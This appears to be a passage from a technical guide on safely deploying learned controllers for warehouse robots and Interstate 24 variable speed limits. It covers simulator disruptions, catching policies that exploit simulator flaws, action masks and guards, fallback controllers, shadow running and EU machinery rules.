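Domain randomisation makes simulation runs less alike by giving each training run slightly different settings. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) lists it among the main ways to make policies work outside simulation, along with better calibration, adaptation and further training on real equipment. In the invented warehouse, each run might use a new picking speed, braking distance and message delay. A policy that depends on robots slipping through half-second gaps would fail in many of these runs. The ranges for these settings should come from measurements, because a policy trained for floors far more slippery than the real one will leave unnecessary gaps between robots in daily operation.

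Engineers count each type of disruption in the incident log to set how often it occurs in the twin, then start it at random times and draw its length from the recorded durations. Using the average duration every time would leave out the long incidents that cause most of the trouble. Staff may clear a fallen box without reporting it, and the recorded start of an incident is usually when someone noticed it. If the policy receives information about a blockage in the twin as soon as it happens, it trains with information it won't have on the floor.

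The next table gives a small set for the invented warehouse, based on an invented log of 100 days.

| Disruption | Frequency and duration | Severe version | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot failure | 6 a day, for 10 to 40 minutes | 6 robots fail together for an hour | Every job assigned within 45 minutes; at least as many deliveries as the existing software |
| Blocked aisle | 2 a day, for 5 to 30 minutes, reported after 1 to 5 | Main aisle blocked for an hour, making trips 20% longer | No robot sent in after the report; deliveries back to normal within 10 minutes of reopening |
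| Order surge | Once every 5 days, with 150 extra jobs in an hour | Surge during another disruption | Every job assigned within 45 minutes; every station gets at least 90% of its containers on time |
| Lost sensor feed | Once every 20 days, with station counts frozen for 1 to 10 minutes | Counts frozen for 30 minutes | Never more than six robots queueing at one station |

Engineers should run the learned controller and the existing software through the same random events so that the comparison is fair. Even a perfect record over a few hundred runs can't rule out rarer failures, which matters later when the operator decides whether to give the controller more authority.

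Disruptions coincide more often than it may seem. At these rates, a blocked aisle would overlap with about one order surge in eight even if the two were unrelated. They probably are related, since busy floors have more fallen boxes.

Some combinations of disruptions are also impossible to pass. Suppose 200 jobs are normally waiting. At 600 assignments an hour, the newest job waits 20 minutes. A surge of 150 jobs raises this to 35 minutes. If six robots then fail, the rate drops to 540 an hour and the wait becomes 39 minutes. If the main aisle is blocked as well, the rate drops to 450 and the wait reaches 47 minutes. Reordering the jobs can't bring them all under 45 minutes. The engineers need a different criterion for this case, perhaps that no job waits more than 50 minutes and that the late jobs aren't all for the same station.

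Engineers should also reserve a few types of disruption for testing, such as a station closing without notice or two robots reporting the same position. Tests with new random versions of familiar disruptions show whether the policy has merely adapted to particular training runs, while tests with unfamiliar types give some idea of how it will handle disruptions nobody anticipated. If the policy fails on one of these types and the engineers then train it on that type, they need a new one for the next test.

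### Why rare events can spoil ordinary days

Engineers often make rare disruptions more frequent in training so that the policy gets more practice handling them. This can change how the policy behaves during normal operation.

In the invented log, the station counts freeze five times in 100 days, for about five minutes each time. That is 0.02% of picking time. Suppose sending a robot to the station with the lowest count saves a minute when the counts are right and loses nine minutes when they are frozen. The policy should then use the counts as long as they are frozen less than 10% of the time, and on the real floor they are frozen far less often than that.

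Now suppose the counts are frozen for 20% of the decisions in training. If the policy can't tell fresh counts from frozen ones, it gets a higher reward by ignoring them. If this choice comes up in one assignment in ten, the site loses 60 robot-minutes an hour, equivalent to permanently switching off one of its 60 robots. The site gives up that capacity to prepare for disruptions that total 25 minutes in 100 days.

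The best fix is to include the age of the counts in the observation, so that the policy can behave differently when they are old. Otherwise, engineers can keep the extra practice but reduce its weight in the training total. Each decision made with frozen counts would get about a thousandth of its usual weight, to reflect how rare such decisions are in practice. Training will then do little to improve the policy's behavior in these cases. This is reasonable if they cause delays of a few minutes, but not if they could injure someone. The specification should cover dangers of that kind with rules outside the reward.

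### Breakdowns on simulated railways

Rail research shows the opposite problem, in which common decisions crowd out rare ones. Much of this work uses Flatland, a simple railway simulator. Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues (2020) explain in *Flatland-RL* that the Swiss Federal Railways already had a simulator of its network and trains, but it was too detailed for quick experiments. Flatland instead puts trains on a grid, with one train to a square. One setting controls the probability of a breakdown, and another controls the range of times it can last.

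Flatland is a generic simulator that generates random track layouts. The researchers used separate layouts for training and testing. With five trains on a small grid, most of their learned methods got between 71% and 86% of trains to their destinations in testing. Conventional planning methods did clearly better. One of them, which the researchers used as a teacher for some of the policies, had gotten every train to its destination.

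In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) ran harder tests with 7 to 80 trains and breakdowns lasting 20 to 50 time steps. The breakdown probability falls from 1 in 540 with 7 trains to 1 in 7,200 with 80. If this is the risk for each train at each step, the fleet has a breakdown about every 80 or 90 steps in every test, so the harder tests have denser traffic but not more frequent breakdowns.

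Earlier policies in this simulator used the same "forward" command to send a waiting train onto the network and to keep a moving train going. Castagna and colleagues found that fewer than 15% of forward commands were departures. Training therefore concentrated on steering, although releasing one train too many can jam the network. The researchers used one policy for departures and another for routes. With 80 trains, about half reached their destinations and no more than 5% deadlocked. The conventional planner and the other methods they tested did worse.

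That ranking depends partly on how the simulator sets train speeds. Castagna and colleagues gave every train the same speed, so about 64 of the 80 trains were active at once, compared with 46 when speeds varied. Two of the rival methods had been designed for varied speeds and did much worse in this comparison than in their original papers.

Another way to give a policy enough practice with rare problems is to teach each skill separately. *Mitigating the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Adaptive Train Scheduling* (2024) alternates between exercises in finding a path, handling breakdowns and different train speeds, and avoiding deadlock, with equal amounts of training on each. This may help a policy learn each skill, but it doesn't reflect how often a real railway needs them, so an operator would still have to check the policy on ordinary days.

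### Catching a policy that exploits the simulator

Suppose the invented warehouse's twin wrongly shows aisle 12 as wide enough for two robots to pass. During training, the policy learns to send robots in from both ends at once because this gets jobs done faster. One trip in seven uses this aisle, and each of those trips becomes two minutes shorter. Deliveries in the twin rise from 600 to 630 an hour. On the real floor, the robots would meet head-on and stop.

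Nobody would find this error by looking at the total, but there are several ways to catch it:

- Break the gain down by aisle, station and time of day. Here, all of it comes from one aisle.
- Look for events that happen often in the twin and never in the site's logs, such as robots passing each other in aisle 12.
- Change the twin slightly. If adding 20 seconds each time two robots pass wipes out the gain, the gain depended on that detail.
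- Run the policy in a second simulator that someone built separately. This won't help if both use the same faulty map.

Kujanpää, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Staff*, use the last of these checks. They tested policies for staffing Amazon's package-sorting lines in two simulators and averaged the results, to avoid rewarding a policy for exploiting the quirks of one. The methods ranked in the same order in both. In a separate experiment with language models, they used the same simulator to generate the training preferences and to measure the 0.6% gain. They warn that those models may have learned patterns that exist only in the simulator.

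### Learning from logs instead

An operator with good records may be able to train a policy without a simulator. In offline reinforcement learning, the software learns from logs of what people observed, what they did and what happened next. These logs contain the results only of actions that people took. If an action is rare in the data, a few lucky cases can make it look much better than it is, and the policy will learn to favour it. Most methods therefore penalise the policy for straying far from past behaviour. This also limits how much the policy can improve, and its responses to disruptions will largely be ones that staff have already tried.

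Kujanpää and colleagues trained policies on almost 42,000 hours of records from 31,366 work shifts. The best policy raised output by 2.4% compared with the managers' recorded decisions. A simpler method, which imitated the managers and then focused on their best shifts, raised it by 2.1%.

Both figures come from simulators learned from data, and the comparison favours the policies. When the researchers replay a manager's decisions, the simulated shift gradually drifts from the real one, but the decisions stay the same. The manager may therefore move a worker to clear a queue that does not exist in the simulation, whereas the policy can respond to the simulated conditions. Kujanpää and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and one of their results suggests how much it matters. A policy that imitated all the managers' decisions, good and bad, still beat the replayed managers by 1.6%. The remaining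 0.8 percentage points may be a better estimate of what the policy gained by learning to improve on those decisions.

The accuracy of the simulators also matters. The one learned simulator with reported errors was off by 15.8% on total output. A hand-built simulator was off by 9.5%, but was much worse at predicting how many items were waiting between stages. Errors of this size don't rule out a real gain of 2.4%, because some of them cancel out over thousands of shifts, but a consistent error that happened to favour the policy would not cancel out.

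In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control*, another Amazon team (Li, Benosman and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to control how fast labelling machines release packages onto conveyors. They used the earlier part of their logs for training and the later part for testing. A random split would have put overlapping periods in both parts and made the test too easy.

The researchers' preferred policy scored 23% higher than the existing control on estimated long-term reward. Its estimated immediate reward was 114% lower on average, and ranged from 17% higher to 226% lower across five training runs. They say this fits a policy that accepts short-term losses for long-term gains, but the wide range could also mean the estimates are unreliable.

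Li and colleagues also tested the policies in a simulator learned from the data. The simulator's error was 22% after eight 15-minute steps. Their preferred policy also ranked first in the simulator, but another policy ranked last, below the existing control, although the estimate from the logs had put it 10% above that control. Neither Amazon team reports a live test, so we cannot yet tell which method was right.

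## Limiting the controller's actions and falling back to a simpler one

A policy that did well in the digital twin can still choose badly on the real site, so engineers put several defences between the policy and the equipment. Suppose a pallet falls across aisle 12 of the invented warehouse and a supervisor closes the aisle. An action mask, which removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, removes every job in aisle 12. If the closure arrives just after the policy has picked one of these jobs, a safety guard checks the choice and blocks it. If a software fault makes the controller skip both steps, the warehouse management system can still reject the command. But if nobody has reported the pallet, all three defences let the robot through, and only its own scanner stops it.

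| Defence | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Action mask | Single commands that break a known rule | A poor choice among the permitted actions |
| Safety guard | Choices that clash with live conditions or with other commands | Problems that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Independent check by the site's control system | Faults in the controller's own software, including its mask and guards | Mistakes in rules or data that both systems share |
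| Fallback controller | A learned controller that crashes, responds late or keeps failing checks | A situation that the simpler method can no longer put right |
| Emergency stop on the machine | A person or obstacle in the robot's path | Late orders, and jams behind the stopped robot |

Extra defences help less if they rely on the same data. If one closure in 20 reaches the site's records late, three checks that use those records will all miss that closure.

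### The Interstate 24 rules

On Interstate 24, the mask and three guards run inside the controller's software. The next table gives an example of each, in the order Zhang and colleagues apply them. Sequences of signs are listed in the direction of travel.

| Rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Removes limits more than 10 mph above the next sign downstream | With 40 downstream, the policy can choose only 30, 40 or 50 |
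| Speed matching | Moves a limit of 30 or 70 closer to the traffic speed | The policy chooses 30 while traffic is moving at 47 mph, and the guard raises it to 50 |
| Segment maximum | Reduces any limit above the legal maximum | 70 becomes 55 |
| Debounce | Lowers a single sign that shows more than both its neighbours | [30, 60, 50] becomes [30, 50, 50] |

The mask always leaves the policy at least one speed to choose, because 30 mph is the lowest speed any sign shows and so is never too far above the speed on the sign downstream.

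Speed matching is the most complicated of the four. When the policy chooses 30, the guard calculates

$$V = \min\left(a + 10,\; f(v)\right)$$

where $a$ is the limit at the next sign downstream and $f(v)$ is the traffic speed rounded up to a multiple of ten. With traffic at 47 mph and 50 downstream, the result is min(60, 50) = 50. With 30 downstream, it is min(40, 50) = 40, so the correction can't break the mask's rule. When the policy chooses 70, the guard replaces it with $f(v)$, but only if occupancy has reached a set threshold.

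The guard never changes a choice of 40, 50 or 60 mph. If the policy chose 60 for traffic moving at 25 mph, with 50 on the next sign, both the mask and speed matching would allow it. Zhang and colleagues concentrated on 30 and 70 because large mismatches are most likely at those speeds.

Guards need their own tests. In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues give a debounce formula that sets the middle sign to the lower of its two neighbours, which would turn [30, 60, 50] into [30, 30, 50]. The 2025 paper uses the higher neighbour, which would give [30, 50, 50]. The 2024 formula may only be a misprint, and both results obey the 10 mph rule, but it would show 30 where the policy had chosen 60. Testing a single worked example is enough to distinguish the two formulas.

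Guards can also interfere with each other, so engineers have to check the final sequence of speed limits as well as each rule. The segment maximum is applied after the mask. Suppose a stretch with a 55 mph maximum begins at one sign, and the policy chooses 70 both there and at the sign before it. The mask allows this because the two limits are equal. The next guard then lowers the second limit to 55, which leaves a drop of 15 mph. Whether drivers on Interstate 24 ever meet such a drop depends on how its 65 and 55 mph stretches are arranged, and the 10 mph rule covers warnings of slow traffic, not permanent changes in the maximum.

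The last check is independent of the controller. SmartWay CS, the software that the traffic management centre uses to run the road, verifies the controller's limits against the constraints before posting them. This protects drivers from a bug in the controller's guards, but it helps less with a faulty radar, because the controller gets its traffic data through SmartWay CS.

### The hours that the 98% hides

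Zhang and colleagues report how often each guard changed a decision during the first six months.

| Signs and hours | Policy's choice stood, % | Speed matching, % | Segment maximum, % | Debounce, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all signs, all hours | 81.3 | 1.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 |
| Westbound, all signs, peak | 78.4 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Eastbound, all signs, all hours | 87.4 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
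| Eastbound, all signs, peak | 84.4 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Westbound, without lower-maximum signs, all hours | 98.4 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Westbound, without lower-maximum signs, peak | 93.0 | 5.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Eastbound, without lower-maximum signs, all hours | 97.6 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Eastbound, without lower-maximum signs, peak | 86.5 | 11.7 | 0 | 1.8 |

The segment maximum overrides all come from the signs with lower legal maxima. An engineer who didn't know about those signs could still have suspected a wrong design assumption from the timing of the overrides. A weak policy should trigger its guards most often in difficult traffic, but this guard is triggered most often when the road is clear, and its share falls from 9.6% to 1.2% in the eastbound peak.

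The other two guards intervene most often at the peak, when speed limit signs are also most needed. The paper's headline figure of "up to 98%" averages peak hours with long stretches of light traffic, when the policy chooses 70 and the guards have no effect. If the peak lasts four hours a day, it accounts for roughly three-quarters of the westbound overrides and more than nine-tenths of the eastbound ones, excluding the signs with lower maxima. In the eastbound peak, the guards change more than 400 decisions an hour.

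An override doesn't necessarily mean the policy made a dangerous choice, and some of the replaced choices might have worked well. According to the 2024 paper, the policy and its mask produce a smooth series of falling limits where free-flowing traffic meets a jam, the main situation the signs are meant for. The guards are needed more where one slow patch follows another or where a jam is clearing. The road agency also wants limits it can easily explain to drivers, and Zhang and colleagues accept that speed matching rules out more unusual strategies for breaking up waves of traffic.

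The shares in the table also count a decision as the policy's own even when the mask removed its first choice, so they overstate how often the unfiltered policy would have complied. Engineers can measure the difference by logging the policy's first choice before the mask applies.

### Looking more than one step ahead

The Interstate 24 mask only has to compare two limits because the controller can lower a sign at any update. Some actions take longer to reverse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve lets in between one and two litres a second, while up to one litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

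Suppose the tank contains 97 litres. A guard that checks only one second ahead would let the controller open the valve, because the level can reach at most 99 litres in that time. But the valve then has to stay open for two more seconds, and the tank may overflow. A shield is a mask or guard that software computes from a model and a set of safety rules. Here, it prevents the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at full flow from that level brings the tank to 99.

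The software finds this limit by treating the problem as a game in which the controller chooses actions and the environment responds in the worst way the model allows. It keeps only the states from which the controller can avoid ever breaking a rule, then permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of those states. The shield can act as a mask, which gives the policy a list of safe actions, or as a guard, which replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

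The model can be crude, and the shield doesn't depend on how the policy works, but the guarantee holds only if the model covers everything the real environment can do. If the real inflow could reach three litres a second, for example, opening the valve at 93 litres could take the tank to 102. In a warehouse, the model would have to cover the longest braking distance and the worst moment for someone to step into an aisle, which may make the shield so restrictive that robots spend much of their time waiting.

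Shielding is attractive for a site whose rules change. *Follow the STARs* (2025) explains that engineers who build the rules into training have to produce a new policy when they change, whereas a shield treats the existing policy as a black box.

### A fallback that can still recover

Sometimes the site needs to take the learned controller out of use altogether. According to Crenshaw's (2008) summary, Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes switching between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one. This arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, began as a way to upgrade control systems safely while they were in operation, much like introducing a learned controller into a running site.

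Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Its normal flight controller is complex software developed for that aircraft. The secondary controller is based on the simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

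Simplex therefore needs a fallback that works and a switch that happens while the fallback can still recover. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) call the states from which the fallback can keep to the safety rules the "recoverable region". They point out that many papers assume a verified fallback and correct switching, which are very strong assumptions. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple software, which must also run on time. A fallback meets neither requirement if it runs on a server that crashes when the learned controller does.

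The hypothetical warehouse's fallback is its old dispatch software, which assigns nine jobs a minute, oldest first. Suppose the 20 oldest jobs all belong to one lorry and have waited 44 minutes because the learned controller keeps assigning other jobs first. None has broken the 45-minute rule yet, but if the fallback takes over now, it can assign only nine of them in the next minute, and the other 11 will be late.

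For every job to be on time, the $k$-th oldest job, which has waited $a_k$ minutes, must satisfy

$$a_k + \frac{k}{9} \le 45$$

For 20 jobs that arrived together, this means switching before they have waited 42.8 minutes. If the takeover takes a minute, the deadline becomes 41.8 minutes. Adhikary and Dey (2026) argue in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing backup controllers don't consider a real-time deadline for correcting a potentially unsafe course.

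The deadline also changes when equipment fails. If breakdowns halve the fallback's rate, it has to take over by 40.6 minutes even with an instant switch. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, notes that in Simplex systems generally, a physical failure can change the system's behavior so much that the original design no longer works.

Engineers can test the fallback in the digital twin by running the learned controller, including through disruptions, and then switching to the fallback at random moments. They should also test switches at the worst moments, when many old jobs are waiting. A test that starts from an ordinary day under the fallback is too easy, because the fallback always takes the oldest job and so rarely lets 20 jobs wait as long as 44 minutes.

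A switching rule can also be too cautious. The mathematics used to prove that a fallback is safe tends to underestimate the recoverable region, so the fallback takes over when it doesn't have to. Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the region during operation:

1. The learned controller proposes a command that would leave the known region, and the fallback takes over.
2. The software analyses what the fallback would do from the state that the command would have led to.
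3. If it can prove that the fallback would be safe there, it adds that state to the region and allows the command next time.
4. If it can't, it looks for a short sequence of commands that would lead back to the region, and adds this to the fallback.

The case studies include a car on a race track. The method needs a mathematical model of both the equipment and the fallback, which a site with 60 robots and a changing group of human pickers is unlikely to have. Such a site would have to rely on tests like those above, which give evidence about the states they cover but prove nothing about the rest.

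### Handing over without a jolt

Even a safe fallback can cause trouble if it takes over abruptly. If the old dispatch software begins by reassigning every job, dozens of robots may turn round in the aisles at once. It is usually better to let robots finish their current trips, unless they are heading for a closed aisle, and have the fallback make only new assignments. The changeover then takes about as long as one trip.

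For a command that varies continuously, such as the speed of a conveyor, engineers start the fallback at the current value and let it move gradually towards the value it would choose itself. This works best if the fallback has already been running in the background on live data, so that it has up-to-date readings when it takes over. Zhang and colleagues ran the older rule-based method this way on Interstate 24 during June 2024 to compare it with the learned policy.

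The operator needs a separate rule for returning control to the learned controller. If the fallback takes over when the oldest job has waited 41 minutes and hands control back when the longest wait drops to 40, the two may alternate every few minutes, and each may reverse the other's decisions. The operator could instead require the longest wait to stay below 30 minutes for a quarter of an hour, and have a person confirm the return.

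### How guards affect the policy

A policy trained without guards may behave oddly when it runs with them. Suppose the guard in the invented warehouse responds to a forbidden job by holding the robot for 30 seconds. The policy then receives almost the same observation and picks the same job again. The robot breaks no safety rule, but it stands still until the aisle reopens, and after 20 minutes the log shows 40 overrides for that one robot. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the policy rank several actions so that the guard can take the first safe one.

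Zhang and colleagues added the Interstate 24 mask only after training. The policy was therefore never trained with its first choice unavailable, and training gave it less incentive to rank the remaining speed limits sensibly. Even so, the later guards left most of its choices unchanged on the road.

Training with a guard causes a different problem, because the policy may come to depend on it. When the guard replaces an unsafe action, the training program can give the policy's original choice the reward earned by the safe replacement, but then the policy doesn't learn to avoid that choice. If the program penalises the choice instead, the policy should make it less often, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed. In both cases the guard has to stay on after training.

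Engineers can measure how much a policy relies on the guards by running it in the digital twin with the guards switched off and counting the violations. Two policies with the same delivery rate may have very different counts. The one with fewer violations is the better choice, because a fault in a guard would do less damage.

### Duties that fall on the machines

Preventing a robot from hitting someone shouldn't depend on the software that assigns jobs. ISO 3691-4, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, assigns duties such as detecting people, braking and emergency stopping to the truck and its system. It also covers the areas where trucks operate. In the invented warehouse, the learned controller can request a faster trip, but the truck's own safety system limits the speed to what its scanners and brakes can handle.

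The European Union's main law on these machines is the 2006 Machinery Directive. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, will replace it on 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). Some texts still give 14 January, but IBF Solutions shows that a later correction changed that date.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires third-party assessment for six higher-risk categories, one of which is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Machinery of this kind must also stay within defined limits however its behaviour evolves. Gowling WLG interprets the assessment duty as covering any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions. However, "self-evolving" could be read more narrowly, to exclude a policy whose weights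 no longer change, so a manufacturer should settle early with an assessor whether the duty applies.

A controller that only assigns jobs will probably fall outside these rules. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, under the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, AI used solely to optimise performance doesn't count as a safety component, but AI whose failure could endanger people does. The operator's choice of defences can therefore change the controller's legal status. The controller is an optimiser if the trucks' scanners protect people whatever it commands, but it takes on a safety function if the operator removes the scanners and relies on the controller to keep trucks out of occupied aisles.

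The same amendments move most AI requirements for machinery out of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead write them into the Machinery Regulation, through rules that apply from 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that this leaves a gap, and gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. There is a gap for AI-specific duties such as data governance, but the third-party assessment and the requirement to stay within defined limits still apply from January 2027.

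ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI Enters into Force* gives a different date, 2 December 2027, for the AI Act's high-risk requirements on standalone systems such as traffic management infrastructure. A European motorway operator that copied the Interstate 24 design might have to meet these requirements.

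## Running the controller on live data without letting it act

Once the defences are in place, engineers can begin shadow running, in which the controller makes decisions on live data but nobody carries them out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, places this step after replay in a digital twin and before a small live trial.

*Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024) uses the term differently. Its policy trains while an existing controller acts, then takes over automatically wherever it estimates that its own action is worth more than the controller's. In a staged deployment, the policy's weights stay fixed during shadow running, and people decide when it gets control.

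The work goes round in a loop:

1. Connect the controller to the live feeds with its mask and guards switched on. Give it an account that can read the site's data but can't send commands.
2. At every decision, log what the controller received, how old each measurement was, the policy's first choice, the choice after the mask and guards, how long the calculation took, and what the site actually did.
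3. Find the disagreements and rank them by how much harm the proposal could have done.
4. Review the worst ones and a random sample of the rest with someone who knows the floor. Decide whether the policy, the data or the existing method was wrong, or whether either action would have been fine.
5. Fix the fault, replay the recorded data through the new version, and return to live data.

The ranking is necessary because disagreements are common. If the learned controller in the invented warehouse picks a different job from the old software in 8,000 of the day's 12,000 assignments, reviewing them all at two minutes each would take 267 hours. Frequent disagreement isn't a fault in itself, since a controller that always agreed with the old software would be pointless. Engineers should also review some of the agreements, because both methods may be wrong.

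The next table gives examples of what a shadow log can reveal.

| Fault | Example from the invented warehouse |
|---|---|
| Missing data | Station 5's count arrives blank after a server restart. The software treats the blank as zero, and the controller proposes sending every free robot there |
| Delay | The calculation takes 0.2 seconds for most of the day but nine seconds at shift changes, when the next assignment is due after six |
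| Interface fault | The site numbers its aisles from 1 and the controller from 0, so the mask closes the aisle next to the blocked one |
| Forbidden proposal | The policy's first choice often lies in a closed aisle, and only the mask prevents it |
| Erratic proposal | The preferred job changes whenever a robot's position reading shifts by half a metre, which is within the sensor's normal error |

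### One disagreement, followed to the end

At 10:14, robot 31 in the hypothetical warehouse becomes free. The existing software gives it the oldest job, taking a container to station 3. The learned controller proposes holding the robot for 30 seconds, although 200 jobs are waiting.

The robot's true charge is 83%, but the log records it as 0.83%. The mask forbids jobs for robots below 20% charge, so holding is the only action left. A firmware update the night before made six of the 60 robots report charge on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100. Nobody noticed, because the existing software doesn't use this reading and relies on a low-battery warning from the robot.

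If the controller had been in charge, it would have held those six robots again and again, and the site would have lost the use of all six, or 360 robot-minutes an hour. The shadow log shows only a twelfth of that loss, because the existing software sends each robot off after a single bad proposal. The six robots receive about 60 assignments an hour, so the log contains about 60 mistaken holds of 30 seconds each, or 30 robot-minutes an hour.

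The engineers correct the scale, add a check for sudden drops in charge, and replay the morning's data. The controller now gives robot 31 a job for station 6 that has waited 17 minutes, instead of the station 3 job that has waited 20. Robot 31's real trip to station 3 took 6.4 minutes. Another robot, starting from a different part of the floor, collected the station 6 container three minutes later and took 5.8 minutes. This second disagreement is much harder to settle, because the engineers can't tell from these times how long robot 31 would have taken to reach station 6, or how long the older job would then have waited.

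Shadow running can't show how the warehouse would run under the learned controller, because every decision in the log starts from robot positions and queues that the existing software produced. After an hour of the learned controller's own assignments, the robots would be in other places and the queues at the stations would be different. If the controller tends to choose nearby jobs, it might crowd robots into one aisle, and shadow running would not reveal the jam.

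Shadow running is also harder when a controller takes its own recent assignments as input. Engineers can feed it the assignments it proposed, which were never carried out, or the existing software's assignments, which it would not receive once it is in control. They should test both and treat any large difference between the results as a warning.

Interstate 24 suits the method better. The software works out the limits for a whole line of signs in one pass, so the limit chosen for each sign's neighbour is still available as an input when none of the limits are displayed. Only the drivers' response is missing. If few drivers respond to the signs, shadow running differs little from live operation, but the signs also can't improve traffic much.

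### The release process on Interstate 24

The Interstate 24 policy ran in open loop from at least 1 January 2024 until its launch on 8 March. Zhang and colleagues used the results to refine the algorithm, including the mask and guards around the policy, until it behaved satisfactorily.

Government Technology's *Study Uses AI to Set Speed Limits on Tennessee Freeway*, a reprint of a *New Scientist* article, describes an early session in which the controller showed operators what it would have decided while the existing software ran the signs. The policy had already passed its tests in simulation with 34 signs. Daniel Work, one of the researchers, recalls that everyone approved for the first five minutes and then began to have doubts. "It failed in the first 10 minutes," he says. The article doesn't explain what went wrong.

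The team now keeps five separate copies of the software environment, each with its own settings. Three are at Vanderbilt University, for development, for testing and for mirroring the live system. The other two are at the Tennessee Department of Transportation, for demonstrations and for running the road. A new version passes through them as follows:

1. Developers debug it on real-time data.
2. It runs in the testing environment for about a month, again on live traffic data, while the researchers watch its behaviour.
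3. In acceptance testing, the team connects it to SmartWay CS, the traffic management centre's software, and works through a checklist of responses and behaviours.
4. The version goes live, and the mirror at Vanderbilt helps the team to spot and fix disruptions.

By December 2024, 16 releases had gone through this process, so shadow running was routine for every release, not only before launch. Some releases refined the speed limit algorithm, while others added unrelated functions or data feeds. A new data feed can break a policy even if the policy itself hasn't changed.

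A month-long test covers the weekly traffic pattern several times but may miss rarer problems. In the hypothetical warehouse, a sensor feed fails about once every 20 days, so a 30-day test has roughly one chance in five of containing no failure. Since the shadow copy controls nothing, engineers can cut its feeds on purpose and study what it proposes.

The difficulties the project reports are mostly about data. Castro and Barbour (2025), in *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, explain that construction delays kept the roadside equipment out of use until June 2023, so the first algorithms had to rely on simulation. They recommend validating devices and data streams before developing a model, and building dashboards straight away, even crude ones. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before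 Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) gives other agencies the same advice. Shadow running that starts late can still find bad data, but that data may already have shaped the controller's policy.

Records of what happened need the same scrutiny. Zhang and colleagues marked 546 unexpected jams by hand on radar plots from 1 January to 20 June 2024. Only 337 had a matching record at the traffic management centre. A reviewer who relied on those records would have marked down the controller for reacting to real jams that the centre had not recorded.

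Reaction times to the same jams need little correction when they come from shadow data. A sign has little influence on when a crash ahead of it starts a jam, so reaction times from the open-loop weeks can reasonably be pooled with those from live operation. The learned controller reacted in under a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rule-based method. However, the jams' starting times came from the radar that also feeds the controller, so neither method's reaction time includes any delay in the radar itself.

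### Who judges the warnings

The warning scores for Interstate 24 depend even more on the choice of instrument. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed traffic speeds on four miles of road and sent a virtual vehicle down each lane every 15 seconds. If a vehicle fell below 30 mph between two signs, the sign it had just passed should have shown 30. A 30 mph warning counted as false if the vehicle stayed above 40 mph until the next sign. The test covered seven westbound signs from 6 to 10 a.m. on 15 weekdays in June 2024.

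| Method | Judged by | Successful warnings, % | False warnings, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Its own radar (approximate) | 98.0 | 8.0 |
| Learned | Independent cameras | 88.6 | 1.6 |
| Rule-based | Independent cameras | 74.4 | 1.7 |

Engineers should have an independent instrument in place before a shadow test begins, because the radar can miss short patches of slow traffic. Castro and Barbour present the 88% as a result for the first year of operation, but the camera results cover a small part of the system at its busiest time.

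When checked against camera footage, the learned controller missed fewer than half as many slowdowns as the rule-based method, with about the same rate of false warnings. This comparison is fairer than most because both methods had the same radar data and traffic. But drivers saw the learned controller's speed limits, while the rule-based method ran in shadow.

That could favour the learned controller. Suppose it shows 30, the rules would have shown 40, and drivers slow to 28 partly because of the sign. The learned controller's 30 counts as a successful warning, and the rules' 40 counts as a miss, even though the slowdown might not have happened if drivers had seen the 40. Drivers don't see the rule-based warnings, so those warnings can't help cause the slowdowns they predict.

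The bias could also run the other way. The rule-based method mostly follows the measured traffic speed, so if the learned controller's signs slow traffic early, the rules may lower their limits sooner than they otherwise would. The logs can't separate the two effects. The researchers expected few drivers to comply, so neither effect seems likely to account for a gap of 14 percentage points, but testing this would require a live trial that alternates between the two methods.

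### Estimating results from old logs

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate what a new policy would achieve from logs of an old one. The usual approach, importance weighting, counts a logged result more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to produce the same actions:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})}\right)G_i$$

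The log contains $n$ stretches of $T$ decisions each, and $G_i$ is the total result of stretch $i$. For each decision, $\pi$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the logged action $a$ given the observation $o$, and $\mu$ is the probability that the old policy would. The weight of a stretch is the product of $\pi/\mu$ over its $T$ decisions.

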